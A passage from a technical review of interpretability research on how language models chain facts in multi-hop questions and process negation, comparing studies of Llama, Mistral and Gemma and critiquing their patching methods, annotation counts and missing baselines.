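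In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model recalled Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, when the prompt described him without naming him. They then increased this recall and tested whether the model made better use of its stored information about him. They found strong evidence that models recall the bridge entity but only moderate evidence that they use it. Larger models were better at recalling the entity but not at using it.

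Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied Patchscopes to questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, they could decode the bridge entity (John Lennon) at the word "Imagine" in 49% of cases, first at layer 7.7 on average. They could decode the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token in 71% of cases, first at layer 16.9 on average. When the model knew both facts but failed the combined question, they could decode the bridge entity almost as often, in 48% of cases, and just as early, so decoding it is weak evidence that the model will use it.

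Biran and colleagues suspected that the second step often starts too late, in layers that no longer hold the necessary fact. They tested this by taking a state from a later layer, inserting it at the same position in an earlier layer, and running the model from there. This back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. They counted a question as solved if any combination of layers worked, so a fixed choice would solve fewer.

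In other failures, the model may not form a usable bridge entity at all. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a test of Qwen2.5-7B on books and their authors. The logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens 78% of the time when the prompt asked directly who wrote a work, but at most 0.1% of the time when the prompt asked where "the person who wrote" the work died. Replacing the state at that point with the model's state when it reads the author's name raised accuracy from 27% to 39%, so a missing author explains some of the errors, but most remained. *Back Attention* (2025) reports the reverse problem in Llama 2 7B, where late layers promote the bridge entity so strongly that it competes with the answer.

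In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) measured how often models can chain two facts when they can't rely on words that occur together. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. Among questions for which a model knew both facts, the best of 41 models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity, which links the two facts, was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. They also found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

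Longer chains fail more often. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions by whether the model knew every individual fact. Their counts give these failure rates for questions where it did:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

### Three conditions for construction

These cases suggest a standard for saying that a model has constructed a concept. The concept's representation should appear before the answer and differ from the representations it was built from, and swapping it for another should change the answer predictably.

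The order in which these concepts appear is hard to establish. In four-step questions, Liu and colleagues could decode the final answer at the last token in Llama-3-8B at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became decodable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.61. They did not find this reversal in two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. If so, an answer decoded early may be a loose association, recalled before the model has used the bridge entity.

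Researchers can test when a representation still affects the output by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that carry out intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of written text. Replacing the state that held an intermediate result with one from another problem made the model give the other problem's answer in up to 90.1% of cases. By the fifth internal step, the figure had fallen to 0.5%.

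A change is predictable if the model gives the answer that belongs to the new concept. In the most effective of those swaps, 98.7% of answers changed, but 8.6% of all answers changed to something other than the predicted one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives an example from models that process images and text. Changing the represented country from Denmark to Jamaica should have changed an airport code from CPH to KIN, but the model answered SIN, which would count as a success if researchers measured only whether the answer changed.

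Researchers can test whether later layers use the concept itself, rather than the ingredients it was built from, by swapping in the model's internal state from a prompt that describes the same concept differently. If they do, the answer should stay the same. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports this control for a model that runs the same layers repeatedly to follow chains of ten facts. Replacing the whole state with one that reached the same entity through a different relation preserved the answer in 98.3% to 99.5% of cases. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked similar replacements during training, and the results suggest that models learn to combine facts in new ways as their representations of an entity become more alike across contexts.

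For negation, the most important test is whether the vector represents something other than the separate words in the prompt. A vector that merely stores "not" and "amphibian" side by side could still appear before the answer, and swapping it could still change the answer predictably.

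## Does a model that reads "not Y" suppress Y or construct "not Y"?

Zhou and colleagues looked for a representation of "not Y" by tracing the effect of "not" through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from the prompt to the answer. They conclude that both models construct "not Y" and also suppress Y, and that construction is more central. Their evidence that both happen is fairly good, but their evidence that construction is more central is weaker, because it rests mainly on how often certain words appear in lists of promoted and demoted tokens.

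### The prompts

The researchers wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, with a correct answer for the positive and the negated version of each. GPT-4 then proposed further combinations of a category X and a property Y, and a program rejected duplicates, which brought the total to 162. The subjects range from animals, sports and foods to operating systems, cities and natural disasters. GPT-4 also put every question into four forms:

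- "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"
- "An animal that is not an amphibian is"
- "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is"
- "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is"

Any oddity in one question can show up four times in the 648 resulting pairs, so the pairs are not independent tests. For the patching experiments, the researchers got more answers by asking GPT-4o for five animals that are amphibians and five that are not.

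### How "not" reaches Y

For an attention head at the end of the prompt to read from the position of "amphibian" whether the word was negated, earlier layers must have put that information there. The probe described in the section on readouts detected it almost perfectly by layer 4 of Llama's 32. Zhou and colleagues fitted the probe ten times, each time testing it on a different tenth of the data that they had held out.

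The probe's near-perfect accuracy favours neither mechanism, because the probe only has to distinguish "not" from "indeed". It would succeed even if attention had only copied the identity of the earlier word to the position of "amphibian". A similar probe could probably distinguish "red" from "blue" at the same position.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, describes a similar early stage for factual statements. The models first add the negation to their information about the statement's relation, then move that information to the final position in the middle-to-late layers. The study found no sign of a separate mechanism that flips the answer at the end.

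### The attention layers that matter

Zhou and colleagues applied Attention Sinking at the last position, to a small window of neighbouring layers at a time, to find the layers in which information about "not Y" reaches that position. They measured negation accuracy, the share of negated prompts on which the right answers have a higher average logit than the wrong ones. In Llama, accuracy fell sharply when the window was centred near layer 14. It rose when they sank layers near 17, where some heads promote the wrong answer, and hardly changed when they sank much later layers. Path patching also pointed to the middle layers, and both methods gave results in Mistral similar to those in Llama.

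Sinking the layers near 14 cuts off everything that attention brings to the last position in those layers, including the information that the question is about animals. Without that information, the model could fail on a negated prompt for reasons that have little to do with "not". Zhou and colleagues report the windowed experiment only for negated prompts, so it can't show by itself that these layers handle negation in particular.

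Path patching makes up for this because the attention output copied from the "indeed" run still contains information about animals and amphibians, and mainly lacks what "not" contributed. The two methods agree on the layers, so attention near layer 14 probably brings information about the negated phrase to the last position, and the model probably depends on it. But neither method shows whether that information raises "dog" or lowers "frog".

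### What the attention near layer 14 writes

Zhou and colleagues therefore applied the logit lens to these attention outputs. The outputs promoted "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean".

"Inland" is the best of these examples. It isn't an answer to a question asking for a city that is not near the ocean, but it describes what all the answers have in common. Promoting every city and then suppressing the coastal ones wouldn't explain why the model promotes "inland". "America" is weaker evidence, because a question about places might promote it anyway. In a summary for general readers, Zhou and colleagues describe the model as representing "not gas" as "solid" or "liquid", but their results include only "solid".

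The outputs also demoted words related to Y. When Y was "Europe", the demoted words included "Europeans", "european" and "europe".

To find out how common this is, the researchers took the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 on every negated prompt and listed the ten tokens that each output promoted most. They gave the lists to another language model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to pick out evidence for "not Y". It was to accept opposites of Y, properties or categories incompatible with Y, and concepts that strongly imply "not Y". It was to ignore punctuation, general topic words and weak connections, and to leave out anything doubtful. They used the same method to look for words related to Y among the ten most demoted tokens. For Llama, the results were:

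| Tokens examined | Words sought | Prompts with a match in at least one layer | Layer with most matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten most promoted | related to "not Y" | over 80% | 14 |
| ten most demoted | related to Y | over 30% | 14 |

Matches are most common at the layer where sinking attention does the most damage. This is good supporting evidence, because errors spread evenly over the layers wouldn't peak there. In Mistral, the matches for "not Y" also follow the patching results.

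These findings partly meet the conditions for construction set out in the previous section. Words such as "solid" appear before the answer and differ from the words in the prompt. But the researchers only swapped activations between "not" and "indeed" versions of the same question. They didn't put the output for "not gas" into a prompt about something else to see whether the answer changed to match.

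It is also unclear where the model combines "not" with Y. Zhou and colleagues think that attention near layer 14 moves a representation the model has already constructed. But "solid" could also arise during the move, if a head that maps words to their opposites attends to "gas" when "not" comes before it. Reading only the output at the last position doesn't distinguish the two.

### From "solid" to "silver"

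Something still has to turn "solid" into a particular answer. Contrastive attribution, which measures how much more a component favours the right answer in one run than in another, led Zhou and colleagues to MLP layers between about 17 and 25 in Llama. They studied only Llama at this stage because a complete set of sparse autoencoders already existed for it. They scored each latent in the same way and read the tokens it promotes. Three examples show how a latent can continue what attention began:

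| Negated phrase | Promoted by attention | Promoted by a later MLP latent |
|---|---|---|
| not a gas at room temperature | "solid" | words for metals, such as "silver" |
| not in Asia | "America" | Western countries and cities, such as "England" and "Paris" |
| not biodegradable | "remaining" | words about waste, such as "plastic" and "litter" |

Examples like these were rare. Of the roughly 1,000 latents that the researchers inspected, they could interpret only 13.

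How they chose latents also affects what they could find. The score favours latents that raise the right answer and lower the wrong one. If the right answer is "silver", a high-scoring latent may well have words like "silver" among its top tokens, whether or not it represents "not gas". But the tokens that these latents demote were mostly uninterpretable, even though the score rewards lowering the wrong answer just as much. This asymmetry does favour construction in these MLP layers, although it comes from a small number of latents.

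Zhou and colleagues didn't remove any latents to test whether the model needs them. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues did intervene on a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They used made-up words so that the model couldn't answer from knowledge of the world. By changing a small set of sparse autoencoder features at layer 10, they could invert the model's logical judgement. These features respond to negation in general, so they are more like the "not" direction in Llama than a vector for "not gas".

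### Chance matches and missing baselines

A prompt counts towards the 80% if a single one of its 90 listed tokens, ten from each of nine layers, matches "not Y". If each token had a 1.8% chance of matching by accident, independently of the others, the share of prompts with a match would be

1 − 0.982⁹⁰ ≈ 80%.

Tokens in real lists are often related, which would lower this figure. But even an annotator who judges the great majority of tokens correctly could find a match by chance in many prompts.

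The annotator's instructions may have encouraged such matches. In their worked example for "not biodegradable", "commercial" counts as a match because it could be related to "unnatural", and "Remaining" counts because it could be related to not decomposing. Yet the same instructions include a rule to ignore weak connections like these.

People also find patterns in lists that have none. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues asked graduate students to look for concepts among the 30 tokens that each vector from the MLP layers promotes most. In GPT-2, the students connected 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% of the tokens from random vectors. In another model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. A count of this kind therefore needs a baseline, but these rates don't carry over directly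 to the study of negation. The students could name any concept but needed at least four tokens for it, whereas gpt-oss-120b looked for a given concept and needed only one token.

A baseline of random vectors would not be enough. Under the Suppression hypothesis, the model first promotes everything in category X, so for "animals that are not amphibians" it could promote the tokens "dog" and "horse". Neither is an amphibian, so the annotator could accept both as evidence for "not Y". They would then count toward construction, even though the Suppression hypothesis also predicts them.

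Annotating the "indeed" prompts too would help. If "dog" is promoted just as often after "indeed an amphibian", its promotion isn't evidence that the model has processed "not". Researchers could also shuffle the Ys, for example by taking the tokens from a "not in Asia" prompt and asking the annotator whether they support "not in Europe". "America" would match both phrases, while "Paris" would match only "not in Asia". A high match rate after shuffling would mean that most matches are weak evidence of which concept the prompt excludes.

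Zhou and colleagues report neither control for their counts, but they ran a random baseline for the models' behaviour. They replaced the right and wrong answers with arbitrary tokens 500 times, and changing "indeed" to "not" always shifted the logit difference less, on average, than it did with the real answers.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) apply stricter controls to a related question in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a 64-dimensional subspace that represents whether the claim is negated, then swapped its contents between prompts.

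A swap can appear to work because it copies the other prompt's answer. Doan and colleagues therefore included swaps for which copying would give the wrong result, and reported each model's lowest accuracy across their controls, which was 88.1% for Qwen3-8B and 77.0% for Phi-4 Mini. They also compared the damage from scrambling a learned subspace with that from scrambling a random one of the same size. A similarly strict count for "not Y" would include a list of tokens only if it matched its own Y and didn't match others.

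Their result also suggests that a model can use "not" without building a combined concept. When judging a claim, these two models seem to represent whether a sentence is negated separately from the event it describes. Naming an animal that is not an amphibian is a different task, however, and may require more than these separate representations.

### Why 80% and 30% cannot rank the mechanisms

Even if every match were genuine, the two percentages would not be comparable. Many more words can count as evidence for construction than for suppression, because "not in Asia" covers every other continent while "in Asia" covers only one.

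The counts also don't measure the size of each effect. Suppose the attention output raises the right answer by 0.5 logits in eight of ten prompts and lowers the wrong answer by 4 logits in three of the ten, both measured against unrelated words. An annotator could then find construction in 80% of the prompts and suppression in 30%. But across the ten prompts, construction would add a total of 4 logits to the difference between the two answers, and suppression would add 12, or three quarters of the change.

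The counts also don't show that the promoted words help the model answer correctly. In comparisons of single pairs of answers, Llama ranks the right one higher on only 50.5% of the negated prompts. Over 80% of the prompts contain evidence for "not Y", so at least 29.5% must contain such evidence and still get the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute these errors to heads in later layers that override the negation. The errors could also occur because some of the promoted words have little effect on the answer. If the words do have an effect, Llama should answer correctly more often on prompts with more evidence for "not Y", but Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison.

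Suppression can also happen without the suppressed word appearing among the demoted tokens. If heads attend less to "amphibian" after "not", they may simply promote "frog" less. Detecting this requires a comparison with the "indeed" prompt, but the annotator saw only outputs from negated prompts. *How Language Models Compute Negation* identifies reduced attention to a statement's subject as a notable way Gemma-3 and Qwen3 move away from the original answer, and Yoon and colleagues also found this kind of weaker retrieval.

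These two studies used facts with one original answer, such as the capital of Spain, so they don't contradict the findings in Llama and Mistral. A model can avoid "Madrid" by retrieving less about Spain. The positive version of "an animal that is not an amphibian" has many possible answers, and reducing the support for all of them may work less well than promoting an alternative. The balance between suppression and construction could therefore depend on the question.

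### Are demoted words as readable as promoted ones?

The comparison between 80% and 30% is also valid only if suppression is as easy to see in the demoted tokens as construction is in the promoted ones. Research on MLP layers gives reasons to doubt this, at least in a model's middle layers.

Geva and colleagues studied cases where an MLP layer in a version of GPT-2 changed the model's top candidate for the next token. They measured how the layer's ten strongest contributions affected the tokens that gained or lost the top place. Tokens that rose to the top and stayed there had an average score of 1.3. Tokens that lost the top place averaged 0.1, so on average the layer was not pushing them down, and they fell behind because other tokens rose. If MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens on all kinds of text, readable promoted tokens on negated prompts may reflect how these layers usually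 work rather than how the model handles "not".

However, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Medium that raise the probability of a coherent group of tokens, such as numbers that could be years, and others that lower the probability of one, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. The first kind becomes more common after the middle of the model, and the second kind becomes much more common at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. A component's lowest-scoring tokens can therefore be readable when it targets a small group of them, but otherwise they may have nothing in common.

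This makes the unreadable tokens that Llama's MLP latents demote more informative, because they suggest that those latents don't target the words for Y. They provide little evidence about later layers, where suppression seems to be more common, and the annotated lists stop at layer 18 of 32. Zhou and colleagues partly address this concern. They found that sinking attention in much later layers hardly affected negation accuracy, and that the MLP layers that scored highly in both of their comparisons ended at about layer 25. Suppression in the last layers may therefore be common without contributing much to the effect of "not".

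Reading a whole layer's output can also hide suppression. In Geva and colleagues' study of GPT-2, excluding common words and punctuation, students connected 36.7% of the top tokens of individual vectors to a concept, but only 11.8% of the top tokens of complete MLP outputs. The attention outputs in the study of negation are also sums over all the heads in a layer. If one head suppresses "frog" while another promotes it, "frog" may not be among the layer's ten most demoted tokens.

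### Other negations and other models

Zhou and colleagues studied only explicit negation with words such as "not". They didn't test words like "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody", whose meanings include negation. The features that Tariq and colleagues found in Gemma-2-27B respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", so models may represent different forms of negation with a shared signal. But a shared signal wouldn't show that models construct "not Y" in the same way for all of these forms.

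The models also had no instruction tuning, and the balance between suppression and construction may differ in chat models. Yoon and colleagues examined the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but they used different questions and measurements, so any difference between the two sets of results can't be attributed to the tuning.

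## Is what the model constructs specific to the excluded concept?

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention promotes words that depend on the excluded concept, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Yoon and colleagues, working mainly with Gemma 3-12B-IT, found little that varies with the excluded concept. They studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which have a single answer when "not" is removed. On their account, the model retrieves "Madrid" less, supports cities in general, and favours a particular city such as "Paris" whichever capital the question excludes. They have good evidence that a general negation signal changes the answer, partly by weakening retrieval. Their evidence that the model supports cities in general and favours a particular one is weaker, because some of their interventions had effects that don't fit the roles they assign to the components.

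### What a specific construction would change

Suppose that "not" always lowers the original answer's logit by 4 by weakening retrieval (the numbers here are invented). The model might then add 3 to the logit for "Paris" every time, or it might add 3 to the logit for every city except the excluded one.

| Question and mechanism | Madrid | Paris | Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of Spain | 8 | 4 | 3 | Madrid |
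| not Spain, "Paris" always favoured | 4 | 7 | 3 | Paris |
| not Spain, every other city raised | 4 | 7 | 6 | Paris |
| capital of France | 4 | 8 | 3 | Paris |
| not France, "Paris" always favoured | 4 | 7 | 3 | Paris |
| not France, every other city raised | 7 | 4 | 6 | Madrid |

Both mechanisms give the same correct answer to the question about Spain. Only the question about France distinguishes them, because there the favoured city is the one to avoid.

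A model can raise the logits of every other city without a vector for "every city except Madrid". It could add 3 to every city's logit and subtract 7 from Madrid's, which gives the same logits as adding 3 to every other city and subtracting 4 from Madrid. Support for the whole category, combined with strong enough suppression, would therefore look like a specific construction at the output.

Weaker retrieval can also affect a specific answer even if its cause is general. If "not" makes attention heads attend less to the country, "Madrid" loses support when the country is Spain and "Paris" loses support when it is France, even without any representation of "not Madrid" or "not Paris" in the model.

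### The route from "not" to the answer

Yoon and colleagues patched attention routes on 1,540 pairs for which Gemma had given a suitable alternative. The table shows how much of the log-probability gap between the two answers each route accounted for.

| Route | Layers with the largest effect | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to the category words ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| category words to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
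| remaining tokens to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the final token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the final token | – | 1.3% |

The order of the peaks suggests that information about "not" reaches the category words first and the final token later. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the words "the capital of" come before "Spain", so what the model computes at those words may mean "not the capital of" but can't depend on which country follows.

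A representation specific to Spain could form at "Spain" itself or at a later token, such as the question mark. These results are consistent with this, since the route from the remaining tokens is as strong as the one from the category words, but they don't show what the remaining tokens contribute.

### A signal that questions share

If the final token received a representation of "every city except Madrid", the change that "not" causes there should differ between questions about Spain and France. Yoon and colleagues compared the change on each question with the average change and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.853 at layer 22 across the six benchmarks. The benchmarks ask about people and colours as well as places, so the direction these changes share can't represent a particular city.

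A similarity this high doesn't rule out specific information. If a change has a cosine of 0.853 with the average direction, its component along that direction accounts for 0.853² ≈ 73% of its squared length. The remaining 27% comes from a perpendicular component about half as long as the whole change, which could be noise or could depend on the question.

The shared direction affects the answer, since subtracting it around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The researchers subtracted it only from the final token's state, but the outputs of later attention and MLP layers also moved back towards their values on the plain question. They therefore call the direction the negation signal.

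Part of this signal may come from the extra word. The negated questions contain "not", while the plain ones have no word in that place, where Zhou and colleagues put "indeed". Comparing the negated questions with ones like "What is indeed the capital of Spain?" would show how much of the direction comes from negation. The extra word alone probably can't explain the return to "Madrid", but it could contribute to the high similarity.

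The strength of the signal varies between models. Removing it at layer 18 of Gemma 3-4B-IT closed 22.1% of the log-probability gap, close to the 24.6% at layer 24 of the 12B model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct responded most at layer 13 and Qwen3.5-9B at layer 18, but on factual questions, removing the signal from Qwen closed only 5.0% of the gap even at layer 16.

### Heads that retrieve the original answer less

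To find out what the signal changes, Yoon and colleagues looked for heads and neurons in later layers. They ranked heads by how much each head's attention from the final token changed under negation, and neurons by an estimate of how much each one favoured the alternative over the original answer.

The paper's main example of weaker retrieval is head 13 in layer 31 (L31H13). On factual questions that Gemma handled successfully, negation reduced the head's attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. Logit-lens readings show that the head's output supports the original answer on plain questions across several answer categories, and supports it less on negated ones.

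The matching intervention had a tiny effect in the predicted direction. The researchers restored only what L31H13 brings from the answer-bearing words, such as "Spain", to its value on the plain question. This raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129 nats, making it about 14% more probable, and lowered the alternative's by 0.028 nats. Together, these changes closed 0.8% of the gap.

Restoring the five top-ranked heads gives 21.4%, well above the 2.1% for random heads from the same layers, but this is limited evidence of retrieval. The intervention restores what the heads carry from every token, and the five include L25H8 and L31H12, which the researchers count as category heads. The route from "Spain" to the final token is better evidence. It covers every head in layers 28 to 31 and reaches 15.6%, mainly through the attention weights.

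In Gemma 3-4B-IT, the top five heads closed 29.5% of the gap, but random heads closed 12.0%, so more than a third of the top five's effect could come from restoring almost any heads in those layers.

### Heads that support the category

Other heads attend more to the category words under negation. According to Yoon and colleagues, these heads support cities in general without choosing one. The readouts are partly consistent with this. In 36 examples covering 13 kinds of question, L25H8 raised the scores of suitable candidates by an average of 0.081 without negation and 0.069 with it. It didn't consistently favour the alternative the model gave.

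These figures also show that L25H8 supports the category about as much on the plain question as on the negated one. This support helps answer the negated question, but negation didn't create it. By contrast, the change in L31H12's output under negation raised the candidates' scores by 0.180 on average and reduced the preference for the original answer.

The researchers report that removing the category heads' outputs lowers preference for answers across the category, but the figures in their appendix contradict this for the original answer. When they removed L25H8's output from negated prompts, the original answer's log-probability rose by 1.468 nats and the alternative's fell by 0.489. If L25H8 supported all cities alike, removing its output should not make "Madrid" more than four times as probable. On these prompts, L25H8 lowers the original answer's probability, either directly or through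 later components that respond to its output.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. Restoring L31H12 to its output on the plain question narrowed the logit gap between the first tokens of the alternative and the original answer by 0.378, and restoring L26H3 narrowed it by 0.125. If a head raised both answers equally, restoring it would leave this gap unchanged, unless later components reacted. The heads may well carry information about the category, but they also help the model exclude the original answer.

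### Neurons that favour particular answers

The neurons Yoon and colleagues identified favour similar candidates whatever the original answer. This is the most direct evidence that what the model constructs is not specific to the excluded concept. If the neurons raised whichever cities the question allowed, they would favour different cities when the question changed from Spain to France.

The intervention results are at least as consistent with the neurons mainly suppressing the original answer. Restoring 256 selected neurons to their activations on the plain question raised the original answer's log-probability by 4.05 nats and lowered the alternative's by 2.47, so the original answer accounted for 62% of the change in the gap between them. Amplifying the neurons' changes also worked mainly by lowering the original answer. The researchers report that the neurons strengthen the alternative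 relative to other candidates in the category, but the appendix gives no numbers for those candidates.

Neurons that merely promote "Paris" wouldn't lower "Madrid" on one question and "Rome" on another to this extent. But some of the 256 neurons may be active on plain questions because earlier heads have retrieved the answer. Those heads retrieve less under negation, so the neurons would be less active, and restoring their activity would bring back support for that particular answer. Their effect would then be specific to the excluded answer only because retrieval is weaker. This would also help explain why restoring the heads and neurons together closed 35.2% of the gap, less than the 46.1% sum of their separate effects.

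There is no single set of negation neurons for all questions either. Across 72 groups of questions about the same relation, each group's 256 highest-ranked neurons included, on average, only about 55 (21.5%) of the overall top 256.

The model may not need to construct a favoured candidate. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found heads that promote a whole category during plain factual recall. These heads raise some cities more than others, in nearly the same pattern whatever the country. If "not" weakens retrieval from "Spain", this pattern would have more influence on the answer. To test this, researchers could compare how the model ranks cities on negated questions with how it ranks them on plain questions about an invented country. Preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends more on the subject in larger models, so Pythia is only a rough guide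 to Gemma.

### Do these components carry the signal in other models?

Yoon and colleagues ran their test on all four models, using negated factual questions. They removed the signal, then restored the selected heads and neurons. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave its original answer.

| Model | Signal removed at layer | Signal removed | Heads and neurons also restored | Difference from restoring random components |
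|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 18 | 50.4 | 34.3 | −12.3 points |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 24 | 56.6 | 17.4 | −39.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | 21.3 | 13.6 | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 11.1 | 2.6 | −7.7 points |

In all four models, restoring the selected components brought back the negated answer more than restoring random ones did, so the signal works partly through them. The effect is much larger in Gemma 3-12B-IT than in the other three models. The test restores heads and neurons together, so it doesn't show that each type has the same role in every model. The detailed readings of individual heads and neurons come only from Gemma 3-12B-IT.

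### Two subspaces

The researchers also examined how negation changes the final token's whole state, using the two types of four-dimensional subspace they had learned with Distributed Alignment Search. The category space affects which kind of answer the model prefers, such as a city or a sport, and a candidate space affects which answer it prefers within one kind.

Yoon and colleagues found that negating a question hardly moved the state within the category space but clearly moved it within the candidate spaces. Within each category, the state tended to move in a similar direction whatever the original answer was. Pushing the state along that direction favoured the answer the model gives most often under negation, such as "Paris". This agrees with their reading of the neurons.

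The evidence for the category result is weaker. The researchers point out that an unchanged position in the category space doesn't prove that later layers still use it on negated questions. The size of the space's effect is also uncertain. The next table shows how far different swaps moved the model's preference towards the other prompt's category, where 100% means a shift as large as the difference between the two prompts.

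| Model | Category space | Random subspace | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 80.1% | 0.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 74.3% | −1.7% | 108.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 141.6% | 0.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 103.5% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

In three of the four models, the four learned dimensions had a larger effect than the whole state that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this pattern largely to training objectives that keep rewarding a stronger effect. The 95% intervals are also wide, from 58% to 280% for Llama. Using several dimensions doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains that one disconnected and one dormant direction, combined with directions that barely vary, can produce the same illusion in a larger subspace.

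The candidate spaces show less inflation. For cities in Gemma 3-12B-IT, swapping the learned space moved the preference by 32.2%, compared with 69.8% for the whole state and 0.1% for random subspaces. But this means that much of what determines the choice of city probably lies outside the learned space's four dimensions.

A representation of "not the capital of Spain" might be in that remainder. Both kinds of space were trained on plain questions, which don't require such a representation, so nothing in training favored including it. Researchers could look for one by training a subspace on pairs of negated questions. If the subspace held this representation, swapping its contents from "not the capital of France" into "not the capital of Spain" should make "Madrid" acceptable and rule out "Paris". If no subspace had this effect, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't build the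 complement.

### Why the two studies find different constructions

Yoon and colleagues present their work as a more detailed account of the two processes that Zhou and colleagues described. This is reasonable for suppression, because lists of demoted tokens can miss weaker retrieval. For construction, the two accounts describe different things. "Solid" depends on "gas" and helps only when the question excludes gases. But support for cities in general is already present when the question excludes nothing, and a preference for "Paris" stays about the same whichever country is excluded.

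The prompts could explain much of the difference between the studies. "Not a gas" excludes a whole class, and ordinary words cover large parts of what remains, so the model can promote "solid" as a step towards "silver". No ordinary word means "every city except Madrid". At best, a logit lens would show such a concept as many cities promoted and "Madrid" demoted, but category support and suppression together produce the same pattern. The results may therefore differ partly because the lens can't distinguish a constructed concept from those two effects when no ordinary word expresses it.

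Instruction tuning could matter too. Removing the negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13 in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the most important attention was near layer 14 in the base version, which Zhou and colleagues used. Tuning doesn't seem to have moved the relevant layers far, but their positions are little evidence of what they output. Running both sets of prompts on both versions would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the tuning.

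Yoon and colleagues also based their account of the mechanism only on successful cases, where the model answered the plain question correctly and gave a suitable alternative under negation. Zhou and colleagues read the promoted tokens on all their negated prompts, including those the model got wrong. Leaving out failures should not hide a construction specific to the excluded concept, since such a construction would make success more likely, but it could make the favoured candidate look more universal than it is. If Gemma usually answers "Paris" to negated questions about capitals, it will repeat the excluded answer on many questions about France, and those questions drop out of the sample. The remaining questions about capitals mostly have "Paris" as the alternative, so ranking neurons by how much they raise the alternative will select neurons that raise "Paris".

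The most informative cases are those where the model successfully avoids an excluded answer that is also its favourite. If the neurons still favour "Paris" when Gemma correctly avoids it on a question about France, their contribution isn't specific to the excluded city, but if they favour other cities, their contribution is at least partly specific. The researchers separated these cases when analysing the models' answers, but not in the measurements of the neurons or the subspaces.

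## Why do models answer negated questions wrongly if they process negation?

Llama-3.1-8B promotes "solid" when a prompt excludes gases, and Gemma 3-12B-IT retrieves "Madrid" less when a question contains "not". Yet both models often give the answer that the question excludes. Zhou and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortcut in which attention in later layers promotes the excluded answer and outweighs the correct processing. Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction for negation is often too weak. The existing experiments support both explanations but can't distinguish between them, because a correction is only weak relative to how strongly the model promotes the excluded answer.

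### Accuracy and sensitivity

Negative accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is the share of negated prompts on which the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one. Positive accuracy is the corresponding share for the prompts with "indeed". Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the logit difference in the right direction:

Δ("not" prompt; dog, frog) > Δ("indeed" prompt; dog, frog)

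With invented logit differences of "dog" over "frog", the measures can come apart:

| "indeed" prompt | "not" prompt | Negated prompt correct | Pair counts as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +1 | yes | yes |
| −5 | −2 | no | yes |
| −5 | −6 | no | no |

In the second row, "not" cuts the odds of "frog" over "dog" from about 148:1 to about 7:1, but "frog" is still more likely.

The second row describes much of what Zhou and colleagues found in six base models with about 7 billion parameters each. Positive accuracy ranged from 91.8% to 96.5%, negative accuracy from 45.2% (Mistral) to 57.6% (Qwen2.5), and sensitivity from 95.1% to 97.8%. In Llama, 97.4% of pairs were sensitive and 49.5% of negated prompts were wrong, so on at least 46.9% of pairs "not" moved the difference the right way but not far enough.

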